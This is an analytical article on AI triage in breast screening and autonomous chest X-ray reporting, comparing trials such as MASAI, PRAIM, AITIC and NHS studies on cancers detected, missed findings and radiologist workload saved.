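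The second reader matters because radiologists often disagree about cancers. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (Bergan, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) cites Norwegian data in which 23% of the cancers found at screening had been judged negative by one of the two readers. Two readers still miss many cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports 5,977 cancers found at screening and 1,812 interval cancers in just over a million Norwegian examinations. If every interval cancer counts as a miss, double reading had a sensitivity of 76.7%.

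A screening programme can use Transpara's score from 1 to 10 to decide how many people read a mammogram. It could send mammograms that score 10 to two readers, those that score 8 or 9 to one, and the rest to none. The two main trials of this score, MASAI in Sweden and AITIC in Córdoba, each used a single cutoff.

### Two readers with AI beside them

The German study PRAIM kept two readers for each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The study used an earlier version of a Vara product that has since been certified to clear mammograms without a human reader. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

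The study used the design that Leibig and colleagues simulated. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist passed one of the most suspicious 1.5% as normal, the safety net showed an alert marking the suspicious area, which the radiologist could accept or reject. The radiologists using AI accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among the examinations the software had tagged as normal.

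After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. This difference doesn't show how much time the tag saved, because normal mammograms may be quicker to read anyway and the researchers could not time the readings done without AI.

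### Why PRAIM is not a randomised comparison

In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the viewer with AI. The AI group consisted of examinations for which at least one of the two readers had submitted the report from that viewer. The two groups may therefore have differed in ways other than the use of AI, which random assignment should prevent.

Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first lacked a way to enlarge all four images together, and because cases were easier to discuss at the consensus meeting if everybody had marked them in the same software. As a result, suspicious mammograms were more likely to end up in the control group, which biased a simple comparison against the AI.

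Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan. They gave most weight to examinations that could plausibly have gone to either group, judging by which radiologists read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal. Before this adjustment, the detection rates were much closer together, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group had the higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4.

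The adjustment seems sensible, and the result held up in several checks. In one, a comparison with no real AI effect gave a difference of only 0.8%, though its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. But weighting can correct only for what the researchers recorded. If a radiologist opened a mammogram, found it difficult and then changed viewers, the data would not fully show it.

### One reader for most women

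MASAI avoided this problem by assigning women at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women screened in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with Transpara scores of 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

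About 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. At that rate, 100 examinations need about 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The reduction measured in the trial was 44.2%.

| | AI group | Two readers without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
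| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The final analysis mainly aimed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its target.

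Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval extends to an increase of 18%. The group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). These figures are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them descriptively, without a formal test.

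The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers were probably slower growing. Some would have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have harmed the woman. All of them count as successes in the sensitivity figure. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers (those still confined to where they started), so harmless findings are less likely to explain the whole gain.

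Stored mammograms from Stavanger help explain why dropping the second reader did so little harm. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023) had Transpara score 949 cancers found at screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram. Only 69 scored below 10, and for 21 of those, just one of the two radiologists had seen anything suspicious. A single reader picked at random would have missed about half of the 21, or roughly 1% of all the cancers. The marks on the images could easily make up for that loss.

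MASAI tested the routing and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Which mammograms its rule sends to two readers also depends on the software version. Version 1.7, used in the trial, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at Norwegian screenings, while version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5%, so the same rule would send more cancers to two readers with version 2.1.

### Replacing one reader everywhere

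A programme can also replace the second reader with software for every woman, which halves the radiologists' initial readings. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD compared the two arrangements on the same women. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The recall rate was 4% lower with AI.

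Software in this role needs good specificity as well as sensitivity, because every scan it flags takes up time at a consensus meeting. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which covered five screening services, an AI system found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader found 7.5. The AI would also have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with the reader's 5.5%.

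### Clearing the lowest scores in Norway

The group behind the MASAI trial had considered leaving low-scoring mammograms unread. Kristina Lång, who later ran the trial, led the 2020 paper *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*. It found that leaving mammograms with scores of 1 to 5 unread would have spared radiologists 53% of examinations, but those examinations included a tenth of the cancers. Lång and her colleagues called that loss unacceptable and expected legal and ethical difficulties whenever unattended software missed a cancer. They suggested using the score to choose between one reader and two.

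Later Norwegian results look better. Bergan and colleagues ran a newer version of Transpara on 99,489 stored examinations from 74,941 women. Clearing examinations with scores of 1 to 5 would have removed 55.4% of the reading and missed 15 of the 688 cancers that radiologists had found, or 2.2%. That is one missed cancer per 3,677 cleared examinations. Raising the limit to 7 would have removed 70.8% of the reading and missed 21 cancers, or 3.1%.

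Koch and colleagues tested the same version on a cancer-enriched sample, with about ten healthy women for each one with cancer. Clearing scores 1 to 5 lost 1.6% of the cancers found at screening and would have spared 39% of the women who had been recalled needlessly. But the same scores also included 74 of the 305 interval cancers, or 24.3%. The enrichment didn't produce that figure, since it changes the ratio of sick to healthy women and not the way cancers spread over the scores. In Bergan and colleagues' ordinary screening data, the share was 44 of 195, or 22.6%. (The two studies share some of the Stavanger data, so they don't confirm each other independently.)

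### Cancers that the readers missed too

Double reading had not led to a cancer diagnosis in any of the 74 women, so they count towards the gross false omission rate but not the net one. The 24.3% figure therefore doesn't measure the harm done by clearing.

Many of these interval cancers were probably impossible to see at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists who knew the diagnosis reviewed the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. They found no sign of cancer in 41% and judged that the original readers had clearly missed it in 17%. The rest had faint signs that only sometimes suggested cancer. Hovda and colleagues also found more aggressive tumours among interval cancers with low AI scores than among those with very high ones, which is consistent with the low-scoring tumours having grown quickly after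 screening.

The 24.3% still matters to the women concerned. A cleared scan does not guarantee that a woman will stay free of cancer until her next screening, and a letter reporting a normal result should not imply that it does. Some of these cancers were visible, so a better reader might have found them, and clearing the scans gives up that chance.

A programme that starts clearing scans also needs these figures to interpret its own results. In Bergan and colleagues' data, a limit of 5 would have cleared the examinations of 59 women who had cancer. Anyone who saw only that total might blame the software for all 59, although radiologists had missed 44 of them before any scans were cleared.

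### A million examinations

Hovda and colleagues tested Vara's software on examinations from ten Norwegian centres between 2004 and 2021. They cleared the lowest-scoring 50%, 70%, 80% or 90% and counted the cancers in each group. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows the trade-off at each step between clearing more examinations and missing more cancers.

| Share cleared | Detected cancers lost | Interval cancers among the cleared | Further examinations cleared per further detected cancer lost |
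|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (19%) | 24,219 |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34%) | 2,366 |
| 80% | 200 (3.3%) | 838 (46%) | 1,094 |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (62%) | 456 |

If nobody had read the 70% of examinations with the lowest AI scores, sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to 75.3%. Beyond 70%, the number of cancers missed per unread examination rises steeply. Each examination normally takes two readings, so raising the unread share from 80% to 90% saves 912 readings for each additional cancer missed. Clinicians who wanted to save at least 1,000 readings per missed cancer would stop at 80%.

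These ratios are much better than in the US data of Bernstein and colleagues, where even a very low limit saved only about 1,400 readings for each cancer missed. The software, women and follow-up all differed, so the comparison is weak evidence of which product is better.

Of the 107 cancers lost at 70%, 40 were borderline cases in which one radiologist had seen nothing and the other had given only a 2. For 12 others, both radiologists had given at least a 3, and Hovda and colleagues think the software should have scored these higher. Twelve is very few among about 712,000 cleared examinations, but missing any one of them would be hard to defend because any reader would probably have acted on it.

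The researchers defined the 70% after scoring all the examinations. A working programme has to fix its limit in advance, so the share it clears will vary. In PRAIM, Vara set its limit to tag 60% of examinations as normal, but it tagged 56.7%.

### Prospective results from Córdoba and Germany

AITIC is the closest thing to a trial of leaving some mammograms unread. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in March 2026, and Allegretto describes them in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The trial included 31,301 women screened in Córdoba between 2022 and 2024. Under the AI strategy, examinations that Transpara rated low risk counted as normal without a reader, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. The trial's registration, as listed in CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba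 (AITIC)*, sets the threshold at a Transpara score of 7.

| | Two readers for everyone | AI strategy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Reduction in reading workload | – | 63.6% |

The AI strategy found about 31 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. The increase in detection came entirely from ordinary mammograms, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, both rates stayed about the same, and the workload fell by 65.5%.

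OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* notes that the trial was paired. Each woman's examination went through both strategies, so women with low scores were still protected by ordinary double reading. That was an ethical way to begin, and it lets researchers count the cancers that would be missed if the software cleared low-scoring scans without a reader. But it also means that no woman in Córdoba depended on the software alone.

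The rise from 6.3 to 7.3 is the gain in cancers found among the retained examinations minus any loss among the cleared ones, so the total could rise even if some cancers were missed. Bernstein and colleagues assumed that readers of a shortened list would find more cancer. The Córdoba readers did, but the AI marks on their images may explain the gain.

Eisemann and colleagues did a similar calculation for PRAIM, working out what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, because the 204 cancers from the safety net outnumber the 20 that would have been lost. Recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists had recalled 1,905 women with tagged examinations in the AI group to find those 20 cancers, so leaving these examinations unread would have avoided 94 false recalls for each cancer lost. Fan and colleagues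 estimated a ratio of 111 false recalls to one cancer for European double reading. By that ratio, the avoided recalls would almost make up for the lost cancers, before counting any saved reading time.

The safety net doesn't depend on clearing, though. Alexander Katalinic, one of the PRAIM researchers, told Inside Precision Medicine that AI should be able to replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for mammograms tagged as normal. Replacing one would still leave a person looking at each of those mammograms.

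No published trial appears to have left low-scoring mammograms entirely unread and then followed the women for interval cancers.

### Dense breasts

Breast density is the share of the breast that is glandular and fibrous tissue rather than fat. Dense tissue can hide tumours because both look white on a mammogram. Women with extremely dense breasts also have four to six times the cancer risk of women with fatty breasts. A lower go limit for these women seems natural, because radiologists would then read more of their mammograms.

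Bergan and colleagues instead simulated clearing scores up to 9 for women with extremely dense breasts and up to 7 for everyone else. Compared with a limit of 7 for all, this would have cleared 1,268 more examinations and missed only two more of the detected cancers. The software seemed to do especially well in dense breasts, where 95% of detected cancers scored 10, compared with 84% in fatty breasts.

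That advantage is partly an illusion, because radiologists find a smaller share of the cancers in dense breasts, and the ones they do find are probably the more obvious ones, which software also finds easily. The result changes when interval cancers are included. The next table uses Bergan and colleagues' counts for all examinations that scored 1 to 9.

| Density | Examinations | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers | All cancers per 10,000 |
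|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grade 1 (fatty) | 18,694 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Grade 2 | 43,940 | 41 | 51 | 21 |
| Grade 3 | 21,214 | 15 | 38 | 25 |
| Grade 4 (extremely dense) | 5,235 | 2 | 13 | 29 |

Among women with a score below 10, those with extremely dense breasts had the lowest rate of cancers found at screening and the highest rate of cancer overall. The last row has only 15 cancers, but the overall rate rises with each grade of breast density.

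In the cost rule for clearing, density therefore has two opposite effects. It raises the probability of cancer, which favours reading the scan, and it lowers the chance that a reader will find the cancer, which makes reading less useful. In Koch and colleagues' sample, double reading had a sensitivity of 93.5% in fatty breasts and 62.8% in extremely dense ones. A score of 10 caught 79.3% and 80.9%, respectively. (The software had an easier task, since 9% of healthy women also scored 10, while the first reader flagged only 2.4% of them.)

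If a department adjusts its limit for breast density by counting only the cancers its radiologists found, it will clear the most mammograms in the density group where radiologists miss the most cancers. It would be safer not to raise the limit for dense breasts on such evidence. Lowering it may not help much either, because the extra readings would be of mammograms on which cancers are hard for people to see. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends offering women with extremely dense breasts an MRI scan every two to four years, which would probably help them more than another reading of the same mammogram. The society accepts that many countries lack the staff to do this.

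### What earlier mammograms add

Radiologists compare a mammogram with the woman's previous ones. A smooth lump that has looked the same for six years is probably harmless, but a new one is less reassuring. Vara's software includes earlier images in its score when they are available, but other products may not.

The cancers that Vara's software scored low in Norway suggest that comparison with earlier mammograms still matters. Among the invasive cancers that radiologists had found in the lowest 70% of scores, the most common signs were asymmetry between the breasts (35%) and a plain mass (31%). Both are often harmless, and Hovda and colleagues point out that radiologists rely on earlier mammograms to judge them. Among the cancers with the highest scores, the most common sign was a mass with spikes, which looks suspicious even without an earlier mammogram.

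Women attending for the first time have no earlier images, and they are more likely to have cancer than women who have come before. In PRAIM's control group, radiologists found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 first-time attenders and 5.2 per 1,000 returning women. A programme that has not tested its limit separately on first-time attenders has good reason to have a person read all their mammograms. This would add little work, since they made up 17% of the women in PRAIM.

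An earlier score may also be informative. Koch and colleagues scored the previous mammograms of 745 women whose cancer radiologists found at a later screening. Of those mammograms, 42% scored 10, compared with 9% of the examinations of healthy women. A programme could send a woman to a reader if her last mammogram scored 10, even when the new score is low. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule. Its benefit depends on how many women with cancer go from a high score to a low one, which a department could count in its own archive.

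The same data also show that a low score does not rule out a later cancer diagnosis. Of those 745 women, 180 (24%) had scored between 1 and 5 at the earlier examination, although some of their cancers may not have existed yet.

### What assisted reading can show about unread scans

In MASAI, a radiologist read every low-scoring mammogram. The trial therefore shows that one reader with AI can replace two readers without it, but it did not test whether having no reader is safe. Any cancers that the single reader caught at low scores count in the AI group's favour, but they would be missed if no one read those mammograms.

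Trials with a human reader can still measure that loss if researchers count the cancers found at each score. The count may be too low if readers know the score, so a fair count requires readers who can't see it. Among examinations tagged as normal in PRAIM, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group (20 cancers) and 2.3 per 10,000 in the control group (25 cancers), where neither reader had used the AI viewer for the report. These numbers are small, and the radiologists' choice of viewer may have affected them. But Eisemann and colleagues themselves say that the tag may make radiologists less likely to recall a woman.

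Comparing interval cancer rates, as MASAI did, would not easily show how many cancers clearing would miss. In PRAIM, both groups together had 45 detected cancers among examinations tagged as normal, or about 0.1 per 1,000 women screened. If clearing turned all of these into interval cancers and the rate rose from MASAI's 1.76 per 1,000 to 1.86, a trial would need roughly three million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. MASAI's margin of 20% corresponds to 0.35 per 1,000, more than three times that rise. Having radiologists read many low-scoring mammograms without knowing the scores would be a far more efficient way to measure the missed cancers.

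Some risks arise only when no radiologist reads the mammogram. For example, a radiologist can notice things that the software was not designed to detect. In the 2020 study led by Lång, one low-scoring cancer was invisible on the mammogram, and radiologists recalled the woman because of a swollen lymph node. Hovda and colleagues left out 4,317 examinations because radiologists had recalled the women for symptoms or poor images. Their software could process only examinations with exactly four images. A programme that clears mammograms without a reader has to identify such women before using the score, and a simulation that leaves them out can't show how often it would fail to do so.

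## Reporting chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist

Software can pick out some chest X-rays that probably need no radiologist, but a smaller share than in breast screening. In Danish, British and American studies, it correctly identified 8% to 21% of all X-rays as normal. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, covered five NHS sites. About one in 400 of the X-rays the software marked as normal had a clinically significant finding.

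### Many diseases and sicker patients

Software that reports a chest X-ray as normal has to rule out pneumonia, tumours, heart failure, a collapsed lung, broken ribs and misplaced tubes, whereas mammography software looks for one disease. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a test on more than 2,000 films in which radiologists identified three common lung diseases more accurately than AI tools did. In most earlier tests, AI only had to decide whether a single disease was present, which is easier than identifying several at once.

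Patients who have chest X-rays are also more likely to be ill than people who have screening mammograms, which raises the false omission rate. Fewer than one in 100 screening mammograms show cancer. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024), two radiologists judged 522 chest films from family doctors' patients and outpatients at an NHS trust and found 12% abnormal. In one of the Danish hospital studies, 72% of films were abnormal.

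Chest X-ray readings are also harder to check than screening readings, which can be compared with biopsies and follow-up. For most chest X-rays, the only available check is another radiologist's opinion, which depends on what that radiologist counts as normal.

### What counts as normal

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that "normal" has no standard meaning. Changes that a radiologist would expect in an old patient with chronic lung disease would be worrying in a young, healthy one. After an operation, an X-ray may show abnormalities that the surgeon expects.

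The strictest definition of normal allows no abnormality at all. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues applied it to Danish hospital films, so even a long-standing change or unusual but harmless anatomy disqualified a film. Lunit, a Korean developer, trained a model to also treat medical devices, bad positioning and poor image quality as abnormal. A Lunit medical director said that no single definition of normal was possible, according to AuntMinnie's *Can ‘normal filtering’ AI save radiologists time?*

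A looser category, "unremarkable", also includes X-rays whose only findings are on an agreed list of harmless ones. An X-ray showing an old, healed rib fracture would fail the strict test but might count as unremarkable. The same Danish group used this category in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). The software in that study can detect up to 124 findings, and AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* reports that 39 of them count as unremarkable.

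The loosest category is "no actionable disease", meaning the film shows nothing a doctor would need to act on. Researchers at Siemens Healthineers used it for American outpatients in *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs*.

| Definition | Patients | Films that meet it | Share of those cleared | Share of all films correctly cleared |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | Danish hospitals | 28% | 28% | 7.8% |
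| Unremarkable (98% sensitivity) | Danish hospitals | 37% | 53% | 20% |
| No actionable disease | US outpatients | 71% | 29% | 21% |

The two Danish studies both used X-rays from four hospitals in January 2020, so the change of definition probably explains much of the difference between 28% and 37%. It doesn't explain all of the rise from 7.8% to 20%, because the studies used different software and the later one accepted more misses.

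A looser definition of normal clears more films, but it limits what can accurately be written in an automatic report. If a film with an old scar is reported as normal, the next radiologist may mistake the scar for something new. Whether a finding needs action also often depends on facts outside the image. For example, a tube in the chest may be in the right place for one patient but left over from last week's treatment in another.

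A film can also be normal by every definition while the patient is ill. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* notes that X-rays detect only four in five lung cancers. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT even if the X-ray is normal. Software that analyses only the image lacks the clinical details in the request that could lead a radiologist to recommend the CT.

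### Why published shares run from 8% to nearly 100%

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The table uses their counts for six of the studies. They calculated some of these counts from published percentages.

| Study population | Films | Abnormal | Cleared | Abnormal films missed |
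|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Danish hospitals (2023 study) | 1,529 | 72% | 8.5% | 0.9% |
| Dutch hospitals | 1,670 | 13% | 53% | 8% |
| Korean health checks | 5,887 | 11% | 43% | 3% |
| Moscow preventive checks | 575,549 | 45% | 55% | 0.1% |
| Visa applicants in the Emirates | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 71% | 4% |
| General population in India | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 99.8% | 33% |

Vasilev and colleagues attribute most of the variation to whether the films came from hospital patients or the general population. But the Danish and Dutch studies both covered inpatients, outpatients and emergency patients, and one classed 72% of films as abnormal and the other 13%. That gap probably has more to do with how the studies defined "abnormal" than with the patients' health.

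In the Indian study, the software classified nearly all the films as normal, including a third of the abnormal ones. The false omission rate was still only 0.1% because disease was so rare.

The Moscow result is the largest from a live service, and it looks too good. According to the review, the software cleared all 315,201 healthy films. The review also reports that 45% of films were abnormal, although it gives the usual range for chest X-rays as 1% to 20%. This may be because the study counted a film as abnormal whenever the software did not clear it.

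The review reports that the software cleared an average of 42.3% of films. It calls this a weighted average, but it is the plain mean across 12 collections of films, so a collection of 810 films counts as much as one of a million. The Danish entry is also wrong, since it uses the 28% of normal films that the software cleared instead of the 8.5% of all films. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. This is hard to reconcile with their own ratings of low certainty for the evidence and high risk of bias in five of the 11 studies.

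### Few misses, but few films cleared

According to AuntMinnie, the 2023 Danish study tested ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. Three chest radiologists decided which of the 1,529 films were abnormal and which of those were critical. ChestLink recognised 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal films (a sensitivity of 99.1%) and 616 of the 617 critical ones.

It cleared 120 of the 429 normal films and missed ten abnormal ones, so one in 13 of the 130 films it cleared was abnormal. Only one of the ten was critical, so most may have had only minor findings. But 130 films are far too few to show that critical misses are rare, because one critical miss in 130 is compatible with a true rate of more than 3%.

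The share of X-rays that ChestLink could report as normal was higher among outpatients, at 11.6%, according to RSNA (2023). Hospitals with many very sick patients would therefore save the least work.

The 2024 study examined how the share changes with the limit. Its software scored each of 85 possible findings, put the scores on a common scale and used the highest as the film's score, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). Lunit's mammography software also uses the highest score. Two chest radiologists had labelled 1,231 of the 1,961 films as remarkable and 730 as unremarkable. The last two columns are calculated from those counts.

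| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films cleared by mistake | Share of cleared films that are remarkable |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | about 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | about 12 | 3% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 | 6% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears about 15 more unremarkable films for each additional miss. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only three or four more per additional miss, which is a poor trade-off. Louis Plesner, who led both studies, told RSNA that AI could report more than half of all normal chest X-rays, but this is true only at the 98.0% setting.

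The press release describes two critical findings that the software missed at that setting but caught at the stricter ones. One was a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, in a patient whose radiologist had sent her for a CT. The other was a catheter that had possibly entered the wrong vein, which the radiologist's report also did not mention. At the 99.0% setting, a department would have read 41 more unremarkable films and caught both findings.

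These sensitivities are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers worked them out on the same films they used to count the cleared ones.

### The software's misses were more serious

In the 2023 study, radiologists' reports mentioned an abnormality on only 72.3% of abnormal films and 93.5% of critical ones. ChestLink missed far fewer, but the comparison is unfair to the radiologists in two ways. Some of their omissions were probably deliberate, because a radiologist may see an old, stable change and not think it worth reporting. ChestLink was also set to be extremely cautious. It treated 309 of the 429 normal films as abnormal, and a radiologist who did the same would also miss very little.

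An older study in the review by Vasilev and colleagues shows the same trade-off. The AI correctly identified 98% of abnormal films but only 38% of normal ones, while the radiologists correctly identified 48% of abnormal films and 96% of normal ones.

The 2024 study made a fairer comparison by setting the software to the same sensitivity as the reports, 87.2%. The software and the reports then each missed 158 of the 1,231 remarkable films. A chest radiologist graded every miss without knowing whether the software or the report had made it. He graded a miss as critical if it would have made him phone the referring doctor, check whether somebody had already acted, or request another scan. A clinically significant miss would have led to some action, and an insignificant one to none.

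| Severity of the miss | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

Only the difference in critical misses was statistically significant. Plesner's explanation is that radiologists, unlike software, interpret an X-ray in light of the patient's condition. A radiologist who knows that a patient has lost weight will look harder for a tumour, and may not bother to mention a bent spine.

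The software needed a sensitivity of 95.4% to reduce its critical misses to 14, the same number as the reports. At that setting, it missed about 57 films, and a quarter of those misses were critical, compared with fewer than a tenth of the reports' misses. An overall sensitivity that would be acceptable in a radiologist is therefore too low for software that works alone. However, only one radiologist graded the misses, and another might have graded them differently.

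### A year at five NHS sites

Storey and colleagues ran a silent trial, in which Annalise CXR Enterprise scored live films but its results didn't affect anyone's care. Over 12 months, the software analysed 63,083 adult chest X-rays. It classified 12,422 (20%) as normal and the rest as abnormal.

Language software extracted the diagnoses from the radiologists' reports. Measured against those diagnoses, the AI had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 35%. Roughly 11,700 films, or 18.5% of all cases, were normal according to both the AI and the reports.

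That leaves about 750 films that the AI classified as normal but the report apparently did not. When experts reviewed the disagreements, they found 412 errors where the language software had misread the report. If all of these were among the 750 films, more than half of the AI's apparent misses were not misses. Correcting them would raise the negative predictive value from the published 94% to about 97%. Faulty labels made clearing scans look more dangerous than it was here, whereas in the head CT study by Angelopoulos and colleagues they made it look safer. A department therefore can't rely on automatic labels without checking a sample by hand.

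After removing the labelling errors, the experts found 31 clinically significant misses, most of them subtle lesions or lesions that overlapped with other structures. The published miss rate of 0.05% is 31 divided by all 63,083 films, including the 50,661 that a radiologist would have read anyway. As a share of the 12,422 films that the AI classified as normal, the misses come to 0.25%, or one in 401. With 31 misses, the true rate probably lies between one in 590 and one in 280, so this version of the software, with this limit, would not meet a target of one in 1,000.

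The 31 are net losses in the sense used for mammograms, since the radiologists had reported the findings. Clearing these films would have saved about 400 readings for each significant finding lost. In the breast screening data of Bernstein and colleagues, a cautious limit saved more than 1,000 readings for each detected cancer lost. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because not every significant finding on a chest X-ray is as serious as a cancer, and some would have been found soon anyway when the patient's symptoms continued.

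The experts reviewed only films where the AI and the report disagreed. If both missed a tumour, the film counted as a correct normal, so the total number of diseased patients among the 12,422 is unknown.

Storey and colleagues suggest that nearly a fifth of films could go to the back of the queue. They don't propose leaving them unread, and their results support delayed reading much better, because a radiologist would still have read all 31 films, only later.

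### Outpatients with no actionable disease

The Siemens study used 14,057 examinations from a chain of imaging centres in the north-eastern United States. Outpatient X-rays should suit automatic clearing, because most outpatients have nothing seriously wrong. The software correctly cleared 2,891 films, or 20.6% of the total. It missed actionable disease in 0.3% of all cases, significant findings in 0.06%, and critical findings in none.

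These percentages also use all films as the denominator. There were about eight significant misses, or roughly one in 350 cleared films. That is close to the rate in the British trial, although the patients and software were different. The two research teams may also have defined "significant" differently, so the match could be a coincidence.

Although 71% of the films were free of actionable disease, the software recognised only 29% of those at a limit strict enough to keep misses rare. A healthier population therefore doesn't guarantee a large saving.

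Each examination included front and side views, so the results may not hold for patients with only one view. Siemens Healthineers paid for the research and employed most of the authors, according to the preprint, *Using AI to Identify Chest Radiographs with No Actionable Disease* (2023). The software was a research version that the company did not sell.

Radiology Business' *AI shows potential to reduce radiologists’ chest X-ray workload* reports that the researchers chose their definition assuming a radiologist would eventually review every case. They proposed a quicker reading for films the software labels harmless, and warned that a wrong label could lead the radiologist to expect a normal film.

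In all these studies, the share of films cleared probably overstates the time saved, because normal films are often quick to read. Nash and colleagues also warn that removing them leaves radiologists with a more tiring list of complex and subtle cases. They suggest putting some normal films back, which would reduce the saving further.

### Do human misses justify software misses?

Supporters of clearing X-rays without a radiologist argue that findings are already missed, so it is unreasonable to demand perfection from software. The Danish figures from 2023 support the premise, since radiologists' reports missed 39 of 597 critical films, while ChestLink missed one of 617.

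But as in breast screening, clearing films can only add misses unless radiologists read the remaining films better than before, because they still make their own errors on those films. ChestLink's high sensitivity shows that it would add few misses, but not that patients would be safer. Plesner seemed to imply that they would be when he said that the 2024 method kept clinically relevant errors below the current standard.

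Software could make patients safer by showing radiologists what it has found, without reporting any X-rays as normal itself. In June 2026, the UK government announced that every NHS trust in England would get chest X-ray tools for this use, as a "second pair of eyes".

Another objection is that software errors may repeat, so software could do more harm than radiologists even if both miss the same number of tumours on the first X-ray. Suppose 100 patients each have a small tumour partly hidden by the heart, and radiologists and software would each miss 20 of the tumours. Some of the radiologists' misses come from tiredness or haste, so if those patients return for another X-ray, a different radiologist will probably find several of the tumours. If the software misses a tumour because it can't recognise that appearance, it may well clear the same patient again. It would also clear similar patients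 at every hospital that uses the product.

None of these studies tested this by running the software on repeat films of the same patients. Most of the missed lesions Storey and colleagues describe were of a similar kind, which is at least consistent with it. But radiologists share blind spots too. In one of the Danish examples, both the software and the report missed a faint rib fracture.

Errors that the software repeats can also be corrected together, unlike radiologists' individual lapses of attention. Once a review finds a pattern of misses, the developer can retrain the software, or the department can write an override that protects every later patient. The pattern is harder to find, however, when no radiologist reads the cleared films.

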